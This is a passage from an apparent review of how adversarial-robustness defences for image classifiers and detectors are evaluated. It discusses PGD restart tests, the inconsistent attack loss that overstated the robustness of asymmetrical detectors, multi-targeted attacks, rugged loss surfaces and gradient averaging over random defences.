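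Yin and colleagues based this interpretation on the results of their attacks on the detectors. Changes that raise a detector's score tend to add visible features of its class to the image, and sometimes turn the image into a valid member of that class. With ordinary classifiers, such changes usually look like noise.

### The restart test

Yin and colleagues test a detector alone by attacking every image from the other classes and comparing the resulting scores with those of clean images from the detector's own class. Their restart tests cover the first detector on each dataset, which recognises the digit 0 on MNIST and aeroplanes on CIFAR-10. The last column gives the rise in 1 − AUC, the share of pairs of one attacked and one clean image that the detector ranks wrongly.

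| Detector and budget | Steps per run | Restarts | AUC, fixed start | AUC, restarts | Rise in 1 − AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, $L_\infty$ 0.5 | 200 | 50 | 0.99830 | 0.99776 | 32% |
| MNIST, $L_2$ 5.0 | 200 | 50 | 0.99578 | 0.99501 | 18% |
| CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ 2/255 | 10 | 10 | 0.9866 | 0.9866 | none |
| CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ 8/255 | 40 | 10 | 0.9234 | 0.9233 | 0.1% |

The 32% rise is small in absolute terms, from 17 wrongly ranked pairs in 10,000 to 22. If Yin and colleagues used the whole MNIST test set, the attack produced about 9,000 images. Five of those images moving from the bottom of the ranking to the top would explain the change. Seven could explain the 18%. Without each image's score, nobody can tell whether restarts helped a little on many images or a lot on a few.

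Yin and colleagues also do not define "fixed start", which presumably means the unchanged image but could also mean one stored random point per image. They do not explain how they combined the restarts either. If they averaged over runs instead of keeping the highest score for each image, the worst-case AUC is lower than the table shows by an unknown amount.

Whichever rule they used, other changes to the attack often mattered more than restarts. They attacked the MNIST $L_2$ detector with two versions of PGD. One takes its steps with the Adam optimiser, which adjusts each step using past gradients, and the other rescales the gradient to a standard length.

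| Attack on the MNIST $L_2$ detector | AUC |
|---|---|
| Adam, 200 steps, fixed start | 0.99578 |
| Adam, 200 steps, 50 restarts | 0.99501 |
| Adam, 2,000 steps | 0.99529 |
| Rescaled gradient, 200 steps | 0.99960 |
| Rescaled gradient, 2,000 steps | 0.99237 |

The single long run with the rescaled gradient lowered the AUC further than 50 restarts with Adam and used a fifth as many gradient computations. With only 200 steps, though, the same version of PGD looked like the weakest attack in the table and understated the share of wrongly ranked pairs by a factor of at least 19. On the $L_\infty$ detector, the 50 restarts worked better, reaching 0.99776, while neither kind of long run got below 0.99795. On CIFAR-10, at the budget of 8/255, one run of 200 steps lowered the AUC to 0.9205, while ten restarts of 40 steps had lowered it only to 0.9233.

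### The other nine detectors

An attacker who wants a dog photograph to pass as something else does not have to choose "aeroplane". Without restarts, the ten CIFAR-10 detectors had these AUCs at the budget of 8/255:

| Detector | AUC | Detector | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 0.9234 | Dog | 0.8557 |
| Car | 0.9553 | Frog | 0.9071 |
| Bird | 0.8393 | Horse | 0.9276 |
| Cat | 0.7893 | Ship | 0.9548 |
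| Deer | 0.8494 | Lorry | 0.9370 |

The cat detector ranked 21% of pairs wrongly, against about 8% for the aeroplane detector. On MNIST at the $L_\infty$ budget of 0.5, the detector for the digit 9 had an AUC of 0.9769, so its share of wrongly ranked pairs was nearly 14 times that of the detector for 0. These differences are far bigger than any restart gap in the table above, and the restart test covered one of the stronger detectors on each dataset. Restarts may well have lowered the cat detector's AUC only slightly too, but that AUC was already much lower, and the cat detector is one of those an attacker would try first.

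The CIFAR-10 figures probably also make the detectors look slightly better than they are, because Yin and colleagues used results on the test images to choose which trained version of each detector to report. They state that they therefore make no claim about how well the detectors generalise.

### A detector that failed against smaller steps

In one experiment in the appendix, a detector passed a test it should have failed. Yin and colleagues trained two aeroplane detectors with a budget of 2/255 and ten PGD steps, using a step size of 0.5 for one and 1.0 for the other (on the 0–255 scale). They then attacked both detectors in two ways.

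| Attack | AUC, trained with steps of 0.5 | AUC, trained with steps of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps of 0.5 | 0.9866 | 0.9965 |
| 40 steps of 0.1 | 0.9892 | 0.8848 |

The detector trained with large steps looks like the better of the two under the coarser attack, but the finer attack raises its share of wrongly ranked pairs from 0.35% to 11.5%. The finer attack is slightly weaker than the coarser one against the other detector.

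The training record suggests a possible cause. The detector trained with large steps needed fewer than a hundred training iterations to separate clean aeroplanes perfectly from the attacked training images. But its AUC for separating clean aeroplanes from other clean images fell to about 0.95 and did not recover. During training, every image from another class had been through the attack. If large steps leave a recognisable pattern in the pixels, a detector can score perfectly by learning that pattern, without learning much about aeroplanes. It would then tend to accept images that lack the pattern, including clean photographs of other things and the results of a finer attack. This explanation fits both failures, but Yin and colleagues do not test it.

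They report no restarts on this detector. Random starting points might have disturbed the pattern and exposed the problem, or the ten coarse steps might have restored the pattern every time. Comparing attacks with and without restarts keeps the step size the same, so finding little difference at ten steps of 0.5 would not have shown whether an attack with smaller steps does better.

### The first attack on the whole system

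All the results so far are for detectors tested alone. Against the integrated system, the attacker must also change the classifier's label. When Yin and colleagues attacked only the classifier on MNIST, the integrated system detected the adversarial examples perfectly, but that attack did not take the detectors into account.

They therefore tried a combined loss, adapted from the one that Carlini and Wagner had used to break earlier detectors. It treats "rejected" as an eleventh class. Let $m$ be the classifier's highest logit, $w$ its highest logit for a wrong class, and $h$ the highest logit among the detectors for wrong classes. The eleventh class gets the logit $(1-h)\,m$, and the attack minimises

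$$\max\big(m,\;(1-h)\,m\big)-w.$$

The loss is designed to reach zero, its minimum, when a wrong class has the highest of the eleven logits. In practice, the search got stuck. Yin and colleagues saw $w$ flip between positive and negative while $h$ stayed at a large negative value, so the detectors still rejected the image.

An example suggests why. Suppose that the classifier already labels the image "cat" with a logit of 2, so $m=w=2$, and that $h=-10$. The eleventh logit is 22 and the loss is 20. Raising $h$ to −9, which is the progress the attacker needs, lowers the loss to 18. Lowering the classifier's logit from 2 to 1 doesn't help the attacker, but it halves the loss to 10. The search therefore tends towards smaller classifier logits. If $m$ and $w$ fall to −0.1 while $h$ stays at −10, the eleventh logit becomes −1.1, which is no longer the highest. The loss is then zero, its minimum,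 although the detector still rejects the image as strongly as before.

Yin and colleagues replaced this loss with one that has two stages. While the classifier's label is still correct, the attack maximises the gap between the best wrong logit and the true one. Once the label is wrong, it maximises the highest logit among the wrong-class detectors:

$$L(x',y)=\begin{cases}\max_{i\ne y}z_i(x')-z_y(x') & \text{if } f(x')=y,\\[2pt] \max_{i\ne y}h_i(x') & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

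Here $z_i$ are the classifier's logits and $y$ is the true class. This was the most effective attack they found against the integrated system on both datasets, and on MNIST it was much more effective than the loss it replaced. They used only the second line against the generative system.

### Why the replacement loss was not consistent

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined this defence along with twelve others. They expected it to survive because it was simple, its parts showed no sign of gradient masking, and Yin and colleagues "seemed to have done everything right", including designing an attack for the full system. The flaw they found is in the second line of the loss, which rewards a high score from any wrong-class detector. To get past the integrated system, the attacker has to satisfy the detector for the class that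 the classifier predicts.

Three made-up versions of the dog photograph show the problem. The classifier labels all three "cat", and the system accepts an image if the cat detector's logit is at least 0.

| Version | Cat detector | Horse detector | Loss | System's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −3 | −1 | Rejects |
| B | −2 | 4 | 4 | Rejects |
| C | 1 | −3 | 1 | Accepts "cat" |

Version B has the highest loss and fails, and version C succeeds with a lower one. An attack that starts at A and moves to B has used up its perturbation budget on the horse detector, which the system never consults. (Tramèr and colleagues describe the loss as raising the scores of all the wrong-class detectors. Strictly, it raises whichever is highest, but the objection holds either way.)

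Restarts cannot fix this and could hide a successful attack. If one start leads to B and another to C, an evaluator who keeps the image with the highest loss will keep B and record the photograph as safe. The evaluator has to check each image against the real system instead.

The generative system has a similar problem, because the attack succeeds only if a wrong-class detector has the highest logit of all ten and that logit is at least $T$. Suppose the dog detector gives the photograph a logit of 5 and the cat detector gives it −2. If a change to the image raises these to 9 and 2, the loss rises from −2 to 2, but the system still answers "dog". Tramèr and colleagues point out that this loss can fail even if the attacker may change the image without limit.

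One result in the original paper looks like an example. To compare their detectors with earlier ones, Yin and colleagues measured the average size of the smallest change that gets an image past the generative system, using the same loss plus a penalty on the size of the change. On MNIST, their best detectors, which had the $L_\infty$ budget of 0.5, required an average $L_2$ change of 5.65, compared with 3.68 for the best earlier method. The search did not limit the size of the change, so it should have succeeded on every image, because an attacker can always replace a 3 with a genuine 8. It succeeded on 94.55%. The loss or poor settings may explain the other 5%, but in either case the attack missed adversarial examples that certainly exist.

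### The multi-targeted attack

The obvious repair is to replace the second line of the loss with $h_{f(x')}(x')$, the score from the detector for whichever class the classifier currently predicts. Tramèr and colleagues rejected this because, if the prediction switches from "cat" to "deer" halfway through the attack, the earlier optimisation against the cat detector is wasted.

They chose the target in advance instead. For a target class $t$, the attack maximises

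$$L(x',t)=\begin{cases}z_t(x')-\max_{i\ne t}z_i(x') & \text{if this margin is below }\kappa,\\[2pt] h_t(x') & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\kappa$ is a small positive constant. With "cat" as the target, the attack first raises the classifier's cat logit until it leads all the others by $\kappa$. From then on it raises only the cat detector's score, because the system does not care how confident the classifier is. The margin keeps the label from flipping back at the next small step. If it does flip back, the first line takes over again.

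The multi-targeted attack repeats this for each of the nine wrong classes, with 100 PGD steps per class, and keeps the best result. For the dog photograph, one run aims only at "cat", another only at "deer", and so on. The attack succeeds if at least one of the nine runs succeeds.

For the generative system, the first line uses the detectors' own logits, $h_t(x')-\max_{i\ne t}h_i(x')$. The attack raises the cat detector's logit and lowers the largest of the others until the cat detector's is the highest, and then focuses on raising the cat detector's score.

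The loss is consistent within each line of the new formula, but not quite across the two. An image that the classifier still gets right, with a margin just below zero, can have a higher loss than one that has changed the label but has a detector logit of −5. The search still works because the gradient points the right way in both cases. But an evaluator choosing the best image from a run or from the nine targets should first discard those without the target label and then compare the detector's scores.

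### What the new attack found

Tramèr and colleagues used a budget of 8/255 to attack the CIFAR-10 detectors that Yin and colleagues released. They set the threshold at a false-positive rate of 5%, which here means the system wrongly rejects 5% of clean images.

| System | Robust accuracy, original attack | Robust accuracy, multi-targeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated | 30% | 11% |
| Generative | 55% | 37% |

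Changing the loss lowered robust accuracy by 19 and 18 percentage points. Doubling the steps to 200 and adding ten random restarts then lowered it by only about 1% more.

Some of the drop could come from extra computation, because nine runs of 100 steps use far more than the original attack, which Yin and colleagues ran with 20 steps on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues do not report what the old loss achieves with 900 steps. Extra computation is unlikely to explain most of the drop, because going from 20 to 500 steps had lowered the aeroplane detector's AUC only from 0.9224 to 0.9203, and the multi-targeted attack also gained little from more steps.

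Robust accuracy is only 11%, even though most of the detectors have AUCs above 0.85, partly because the attacker can choose among nine of them. Suppose that a determined attack on the dog photograph has a 22% chance of getting past any one wrong-class detector, and that these chances are independent. All nine attacks then fail with probability $0.78^9$, or about 11%. The real chances vary between classes and are unlikely to be independent, but the calculation shows how a system can stop only one attack in nine when each detector stops nearly four in five. Changing the label as well uses some of the attacker's budget, though not much against an undefended classifier.

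So the restart test on single detectors and the re-evaluation do not contradict each other. For a detector alone, the loss is that detector's score, which is consistent by construction, and the small gap is decent evidence that PGD was already doing about as well as it could against the aeroplane detector from most starting points. The mistake was in a part of the evaluation that those restarts did not test. Running the restart test on the whole system with the old loss would not have reliably found it either, because restarts help an attack reach higher values of its loss, and in this case the highest value could belong to an image that the system rejects.

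### How much robustness is left

The generative system still handles 37% of attacked images correctly, although Tramèr and colleagues note that adversarial training alone does better. (Yin and colleagues had measured 47% for such a classifier, the one built by Mądry and colleagues, under a weaker attack.) Tramèr and colleagues trace part of the remaining weakness to the asymmetry in training. The cat detector learns to give attacked images of dogs a low score, but the dog detector never learns to keep giving them a high one. An attacker can therefore make "cat" the highest-scoring class partly by lowering the score for "dog". Tramèr and colleagues suggest that training every detector on attacked images of every class might produce a stronger defence, but they did not try it.

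They give four reasons to think a better attack would not lower the figures much further. The defence is simple and shows no sign of gradient masking. Attacking the detectors produces images that look like members of the target class, as it does with other robust models. The attack is also simple, which leaves less room for bugs or wasted effort. Finally, more steps and restarts added only about 1%.

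That last reason is the weakest, because the original evaluation had passed much the same check. The check is more convincing here because the new loss directly represents what the attacker needs, but the figures of 11% and 37% are still upper bounds. Tramèr and colleagues say so, and they leave lowering them as an exercise for the reader, especially the figure for the generative system.

### The other twelve defences

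In the same study, Tramèr and colleagues found faults in all thirteen defences they examined, which had appeared at three leading machine-learning conferences. They substantially lowered the accuracy of every defence, in most cases to that of an undefended model. By that measure, the asymmetrical detectors did better than most.

Carelessness does not explain the result. By the authors' count, the share of new defences evaluated with an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. But many of these attacks were copied from one that had broken an earlier defence, with little thought about whether it suited the new one. The combined loss that got stuck for Yin and colleagues was also reused from an earlier attack, but they deserve credit for noticing that it failed and designing another.

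Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break the thirteen defences, and their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers. They list inconsistent losses among the causes for five of the thirteen, and they distinguish this fault from the more familiar problem of a loss that is hard to optimise. More steps, a different algorithm or more starting points may solve that problem, but an attack with an inconsistent loss may fail even if the optimiser is perfect.

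They also found several defences where the attack used in *training* was too weak, so the finished model could not resist a stronger attack. The asymmetrical detectors are among these because the response of the true class's detector was untrained. The aeroplane detector trained with steps of 1.0 is an even clearer example, which Yin and colleagues had found themselves.

### Later versions

The researchers behind all but one of the thirteen defences acknowledged that the attacks worked; the remaining group did not reply to the first message. Yin and colleagues have since revised their paper, in August and October 2022, and it is now titled *GAT*, for "generative adversarial training". A footnote to the abstract directs readers to Tramèr and colleagues for "a thorough evaluation" of the method. The body still has the original restart results and two-stage loss, so a reader who skips the footnote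 may not realise that the robust accuracy reported for the integrated system is almost three times too high.

The central claim has become more modest. In its 2020 conference abstract, *GAT* claimed a "performance guarantee" against attackers with a limited budget. The 2022 abstract says that the method "can withstand" such attacks. The guarantee was never justified, since the evidence came from tests with PGD, and even the weaker claim is hard to reconcile with the integrated system's robust accuracy of 11%.

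*Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) introduces RADAR, a method that trains a detector against attacks on itself, and reports tests on three datasets and six detector architectures. It presents hardening detectors instead of classifiers as a new paradigm, but Yin and colleagues had already trained a detector this way five years earlier. They cite a 2017 attempt by Metzen and colleagues, which proved much less effective once attackers adapted to it.

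## What a large gap can mean

Yin and colleagues found almost no restart gap on the detectors they tested. A large gap shows that one fixed start was not enough to measure a detector's strength, but it can have several causes. The detector's score may have so many small peaks that most searches get stuck on a poor one. The score may instead have only the mild unevenness of any neural network, so that restarts help on a minority of photographs. Or the detector may give random answers, in which case some of the extra successes are luck. The cause affects how much further the result would fall under a stronger attack.

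Most of the evidence comes from plain classifiers, where the attacker raises the classifier's loss instead of a detector's score.

### A rugged loss surface

PGD takes steps in directions that increase the loss, so it tends to end near a local maximum, a point where every small move lowers the loss. If the loss has many local maxima with very different values, the loss the attack reaches depends largely on where it starts.

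Two training methods that need little extra computation produce classifiers like this. *Clean logit pairing* takes two random training images, usually of different classes, and penalises the difference between their logits. *Logit squeezing* penalises large logits directly. Both discourage confident predictions without training on attacked images. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) introduced both methods in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* and were surprised to find high robustness on MNIST, but their MNIST attack was a single run of PGD with 40 steps.

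Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, trained their own versions because Kannan and colleagues had not released theirs. They attacked 1,000 MNIST test images with an $L_\infty$ budget of 76.5 levels out of 255. They started with the usual settings, then searched for a better step size and number of steps, then ran the tuned attack from 10,000 random starts. The table gives the robust accuracy, with an adversarially trained classifier for comparison.

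| Classifier | 40 steps of 2.55, 1 start | 200 steps of 50, 1 start | 200 steps of 50, 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

For clean logit pairing, tuning accounts for 33 points of the 58-point fall between the first and last columns, and restarts account for 25. For logit squeezing, tuning accounts for 32 points and restarts for 34. Comparing only the first and last columns would wrongly credit the whole fall to restarts. The split also depends on the order in which the changes were made. A run of 10,000 starts with the smaller steps might have found many of the same adversarial examples, but Mosbach and colleagues report no such run. Their single start was also a random point, so the fall between the last two columns is not exactly a restart gap, which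 would include a run from the unchanged image.

The tuning helped so much partly because the usual settings are too short for random starts. Forty steps of 2.55 levels cover at most 102 levels, but a pixel that starts at one edge of the budget has to travel 153 to reach the other. Steps of 50 levels cover that distance in four moves and can also jump over narrow bumps that would stop a finer search. On a smooth surface, however, steps this large would overshoot. Mosbach and colleagues therefore recommend a full search over step sizes and numbers of steps, as well as many restarts.

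They also plotted the final loss from each of the 10,000 starts, one image at a time, for the classifier trained with clean logit pairing. A line on each plot marks a loss of $-\ln(0.1)$, or about 2.3. At that loss the classifier gives the true digit a probability of 10%. The other nine digits share the remaining 90%, so at least one of them has 10% or more, and any higher loss guarantees a wrong answer. For some images, only a good starting point took the loss past the line. (An attack can succeed below it too. If the classifier gives the true digit 40% and another digit 50%, the loss is only 0.92 but the answer is wrong.)

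Plots of the loss surface give similar evidence, but it is less reliable. When Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss along two random directions around an image, the surfaces for clean logit pairing had many local maxima. But another of their classifiers had a local maximum at the unchanged image, where a fixed-start attack begins, and its robust accuracy was still 88.9% under an attack with 10,000 starts. A plot along two directions leaves out nearly all of the 784 dimensions an attacker can use on an MNIST image.

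Attacks that do not use the model's gradients can also get stuck on a rugged loss surface. Mosbach and colleagues tried SPSA, which estimates the slope by comparing the loss at random nearby points. A single run reduced robust accuracy to 44.8% for clean logit pairing and 54.1% for logit squeezing. These accuracies are lower than those from the usual PGD settings but higher than those from tuned PGD with one start. SPSA still climbs the local slope, so the same small peaks can stop it. An evaluator who had already tuned PGD and then used SPSA to check for masking would have found the gradient attack stronger, and might have concluded that the gradients were not masked.

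*Square Attack* (2019) tests a different kind of search on the same classifiers. At each step, it changes a random square patch of the image and keeps the change if it helps the attack, without estimating a gradient. One run with 20,000 queries per image reduced accuracy to 6.1% for clean logit pairing and 2.6% for logit squeezing. PGD with 10,000 starts had needed up to two million gradient computations per image to reach 4.1% and 5.0%. It probably still missed some adversarial examples against logit squeezing.

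On some rugged loss surfaces, most of the drop in accuracy comes from running the attack for longer. Adversarial logit pairing, the main method that Kannan and colleagues proposed, pairs each training image with an attacked version of itself. They reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, under attacks of at most ten steps that aimed for a particular wrong label. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps and cut the accuracy to 0.6%. They found that the loss around the images was bumpier than for an undefended classifier, and that PGD took longer to converge but did converge. (Kannan and colleagues told them that the 27.9% came from different, unreleased models.) On CIFAR-10, Mosbach and colleagues lowered the accuracy of logit squeezing from 27.0% to 7.0% by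 tuning PGD, and then to 1.7% by adding 100 restarts.

### Ordinary local maxima

Restarts also lowered the accuracy of the adversarially trained classifier in the table, from 92.7% to 88.0%. They broke 47 of the 1,000 images, or 5% of those that had survived one start, compared with 86% for clean logit pairing. The adversarially trained classifier's change looks more serious when measured by error rate, which rose by nearly two-thirds, from 7.3% to 12.0%.

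A fall of this size is normal. Croce and Hein note that most attacks benefit from random restarts, especially against classifiers trained to be robust. Mądry and colleagues saw similar falls on the MNIST classifier they trained with PGD examples:

| PGD attack | 1 start | 20 starts |
|---|---|---|
| 40 steps | 93.2% | 90.4% |
| 100 steps | 91.8% | 89.3% |

They released this classifier as a public challenge, and other researchers used a great deal of computing power to attack it. When *Square Attack* appeared, the best attack with full access to the model had lowered the accuracy to 88.13%, only 1.2 points below the strongest result in the table. Fifty runs of the square-patch search, which uses no gradients, lowered it to 88.25%. Two such different methods would probably not come within 0.12 points of each other if the gradients had led the first to miss many adversarial examples.

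That evidence covers only the $L_\infty$ budget the classifier was trained for. Under an $L_2$ budget of 3, PGD with 100 starts left accuracy at 12.7%, and a single run of the square-patch search lowered it to 0.6%. The same classifier can therefore have a modest gap under one norm and severe masking under another, so an evaluator has to repeat the comparison for every norm the defence covers.

A second example shows that restarts can help after longer runs have stopped helping. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, adversarially trained a classifier on small ImageNet pictures and then on CIFAR-10. Its robust accuracy was 57.4% under 20 steps of PGD and 57.2% under 100, which suggests the attack had converged. Mosbach then ran 100 steps from 1,000 random starts and got 52.9%. The runs may well have converged to different local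 maxima.

The size of that fall is uncertain because Mosbach used a sample of 1,000 test images. If the 57.2% comes from the full set of 10,000, sampling error alone could move the second figure by about 3 points either way. The fall is probably real, but its true size could be nearer 1 point or 7 than the measured 4.3. Running the one-start attack on the same 1,000 images would have removed most of this uncertainty.

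These results seem to conflict with an experiment by Mądry and colleagues, who found that local maxima tend to have similar losses. They took five images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each image until the loss stopped rising, using both normally trained and adversarially trained networks. For each image and network, the final losses fell in a narrow range without outliers, and they were much lower on the adversarially trained networks.

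The runs ended at different local maxima. The distances between these maxima were close to those between random points within the perturbation budget, and their directions from the original image were nearly at right angles. Along a straight line from one maximum to another, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. Mądry and colleagues concluded that other attacks using only gradients were unlikely to do much better than PGD. They acknowledged that isolated maxima with much higher losses might exist, but argued that these would be hard to find with such attacks.

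Their finding is compatible with a restart gap of a few points. An image near the classifier's decision boundary can change its label with only a small change in loss. Suppose two classes share all the probability, so the label flips when the loss passes $-\ln(0.5)$, or 0.69. If the runs on one image end with losses between 0.60 and 0.75, the losses are tightly grouped, but some runs succeed and others fail. Similarly, runs with only slightly different detector scores can fall on opposite sides of the detector's threshold.

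Five images per dataset are also too few to reliably reveal an uncommon problem. If one image in 20 has a rare, much higher maximum, a random sample of five will include no such image 77% of the time. The results also cover only the networks that Mądry and colleagues tested. Mosbach and colleagues attacked networks trained with clean logit pairing, using a tenth as many starts per image, and still found images where the attack's success depended on the starting point.

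### Random answers

The detectors discussed so far always give the same image the same score. Others add random noise to the image or make random choices inside the network, so their scores vary. Suppose such a detector wrongly accepts a particular image 5% of the time. An attacker who submits that image 50 times, unchanged, will get it accepted at least once with probability $1-0.95^{50}$, or about 92%.

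A PGD evaluation can have far more chances to succeed by luck. If it records the highest score along every path, 50 runs of 100 steps give it 5,000 chances. Even a detector that errs once in 1,000 queries would then fail at least once on 99.3% of photographs, assuming independent errors. The single run from a fixed start has only 100 chances and would succeed on about 10%. This produces a very large restart gap, even though the attack may not have weakened the detector at all.

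Resubmission is still a real threat wherever attackers can try again cheaply. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call it the "Nag Factor". If a random classifier labels an image correctly with probability $p$, it does so $N$ times in a row with probability $p^N$. A classifier that reuses the same noise gives the same answer every time, so repetition does not help the attacker. On one attempt, the two versions have the same expected accuracy, so over many attempts the random version can only do worse on average. (For a single image, the fixed noise may happen to be a bad draw that makes the classifier wrong every time.)

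Lucas and colleagues checked this on randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. The random version's accuracy fell as the attacker made more attempts, even with 100 noisy copies per vote, while accuracy with fixed noise stayed level.

Tramèr and colleagues found the problem by accident while testing a classifier by Li and colleagues, which draws ten random internal codes for each possible label and scores how well the codes reconstruct the image and the label. They added random noise to MNIST images, with many restarts and no gradients. Accuracy fell below 50% after a few thousand tries, mostly because of the repetition rather than because the classifier was fragile under noise. When they submitted clean test images several times in a row, the classifier mislabelled them 5–10% of the time.

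If every image had a 5% error rate, 100 tries per image would have caused an error on over 99% of them, so the rate presumably varied widely between images. Drawing more codes for each decision makes the answers more consistent but takes more computation.

The same classifier also had a more serious weakness. Tramèr and colleagues drew 100 codes instead of ten while building the attack, and targeted the one part of the score that differed much between labels. The resulting images lowered the accuracy of the original ten-code version to below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, without relying on a favourable random draw. Their final MNIST attacks, which also had to get past a detector, succeeded on about 90% of draws. When they fixed the noise, which left the classifier just as accurate on clean images, a simple PGD attack succeeded on every image. The failures on the remaining draws were therefore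 probably due to the classifier's randomness and not to a weak attack.

### Averaging the gradient

Randomness can also hide adversarial examples, because the gradient changes with every draw. The usual remedy of averaging over draws is called *expectation over transformation*. At each step, PGD makes $n$ new draws $r_1,\dots,r_n$ and follows the average gradient:

$$g_t=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x L(f_{r_i}(x^t),y).$$

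Suppose the gradient for the red value on the dog's ear averages +1, so that raising the value helps the attacker, but varies between draws with a standard deviation of 10. If the variation follows a normal distribution, a single draw has the right sign only 54% of the time. The average of 40 draws has a standard deviation of $10/\sqrt{40}$, or 1.6, and has the right sign 74% of the time, which rises to 98% with 400 draws. Forty restarts take as much computation as averaging 40 draws at each step, but each step of a restart still relies on a single draw, which has the right sign only 54% of the time.

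The ME-Net defence shows how much this can matter. It deletes random pixels, fills them in by a mathematical reconstruction, and classifies the result. Its developers tested it with many restarts but did not average the gradients. Tramèr and colleagues reproduced their main attack and then added an average over 40 random deletions at each step:

| ME-Net version | One draw per step | Average of 40 draws |
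|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 35% | 15% |
| Adversarial training | 50% | 32% |

Adversarial training without ME-Net achieves more than 40% with the same kind of network, which is better than the second version. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that the attack used in training was too weak, since it did not average over the randomness either.

The averaging has to happen inside the attack, because averaging the results of several failed attacks does not recover the direction that each of them missed. The paper on another defence, Mixup Inference, ran PGD several times, averaged the finished perturbations, and measured an accuracy of roughly 57%. Tramèr and colleagues instead used the defence's own mixing of several images to steady the gradient at each step. This reduced accuracy to 43.9%, compared with 42.5% for the classifier without the defence.

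Averaging takes a lot of computation. *ADBM* (2024), which tests defences that clean up images with a diffusion model, uses 200 PGD steps with 20 draws each. That makes 4,000 gradient computations per image for one start, each through the whole clean-up process. The paper justifies this much computation by arguing that a weaker evaluation could create false confidence. Tramèr and colleagues point out that averaging also cannot fix an attack with the wrong objective.

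Not every random defence has these problems. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing*, built a classifier that adds noise to its internal features, takes 100 votes, and rejects the image if the winning class has 32 votes or fewer. Increasing PGD from one start to ten changed the accuracy on accepted images only from 67.9% to 67.7%, and averaging the gradient did not strengthen the attack. Taking 100 votes makes each answer fairly steady, so luck has less room to create a gap. (Attacks with other losses did lower the accuracy, to 56.2%.)

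### Telling the causes apart

It makes sense to check for chance first, because random scores make every other comparison hard to interpret. The evaluator submits the same images repeatedly and sees whether the scores change. If they do, a useful control is to submit the final image from the fixed-start attack as many times as the restart attack queried the detector. Any rise in the success rate in this control comes from repetition alone.

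The evaluator should also score the winning images again on new random draws. Suppose the restart attack gets the dog photograph accepted as a cat, and the evaluator then submits the winning version and the fixed-start version 200 times each. If the detector accepts the winning version ten times and the fixed-start version about as often, the success was luck. If it accepts the winning version 180 times, the attack found a real adversarial example. If it accepts the winning version 40 times and the fixed-start version ten, the attack has raised the chance per attempt from 5% to 20%, and an attacker can resubmit the image until the detector accepts it.

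The 200 draws must be separate from those used to pick the winner. Choosing the highest of many noisy scores favours images that happened to get a good draw, so the winner's original score is too high on average.

*Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) found that checking a finished attack on a single new draw gave very unstable results, even when the attack had averaged its gradients over 20 draws. It therefore also reports a majority vote over 50 new draws. For one defence, this check took 27 seconds per image, compared with 13 minutes for the full evaluation.

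A majority vote changes what the evaluator is measuring. An adversarial example that works on 60% of draws gets a majority of 50 draws about 90% of the time, while one that works on 40% does so only about 6% of the time. If the real detector makes each decision from a single draw, the better figures are the average success rate per draw and the success rate over as many attempts as an attacker could make. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that researchers still disagree about how to treat randomness in these tests.

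Fixing the noise is another way to remove luck, because any remaining gap must then come from the search, but it can also change the defence. Lucas and colleagues fixed the noise in DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and removes it with a diffusion model before classification. The random version had a robust accuracy of 88%, the version with one fixed noise pattern had 67%, and a version that rotated through three patterns did as well as the random one. They conclude that most of the robustness comes from the noise removal. The 21-point difference between the random version and the version with one fixed pattern could be a real benefit of randomness or a failure of the attack. An attack that averaged its gradient over all three patterns would help to show which.

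After ruling out chance, the evaluator can tune the step size and the number of steps, then measure the gap again. Any part of the gap that disappears was due to the settings. If a large gap remains, the saved results from each start help to show whether the surface is rugged. On a rugged surface, the final scores for one photograph often differ widely, and restarts break a large share of the photographs that survived the first run. With ordinary local maxima, the scores are closer together and restarts fail on most of those photographs. The shares of 86% and 5% in the MNIST study came from 10,000 starts, so they are not cut-offs for a test with ten.

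Another check is to run a search that does not follow the local slope. On clean logit pairing, one run of the square-patch search left 6.1% accuracy, while one run of tuned PGD left 29.1%. On the MNIST classifier of Mądry and colleagues, under its own $L_\infty$ budget, 50 runs of the square-patch search only matched the best gradient attacks. SPSA would have been a poor choice for this check because it did worse than tuned PGD on the classifiers with the most rugged loss surfaces.

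Some classifiers fall between the two patterns. Mosbach and colleagues also combined adversarial training with adversarial logit pairing. With the usual PGD settings, the combination looked better than adversarial training alone, at 96.6% compared with 95.2%. After 10,000 starts it looked worse, at 85.7% compared with 88.0%, although a difference of 23 images in 1,000 could be chance. Restarts broke about 9% of its surviving images, compared with 5% for adversarial training alone. In other experiments the pairing seemed to help slightly, but Mosbach and colleagues could not say whether that gain was real robustness or came from a distorted loss surface.

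## Small gaps when gradients mislead from every start

Restarts help an attack only if some of the starting points lie where the gradient leads towards an adversarial example. If none do, a thousand restarts work no better than one, and the restart gap is close to zero even if the model is very fragile. A wrong objective can have the same effect, as it did with the asymmetrical detectors, but in the cases below the objective is sound and the problem is the gradient. These cases all involve image classifiers without detectors.

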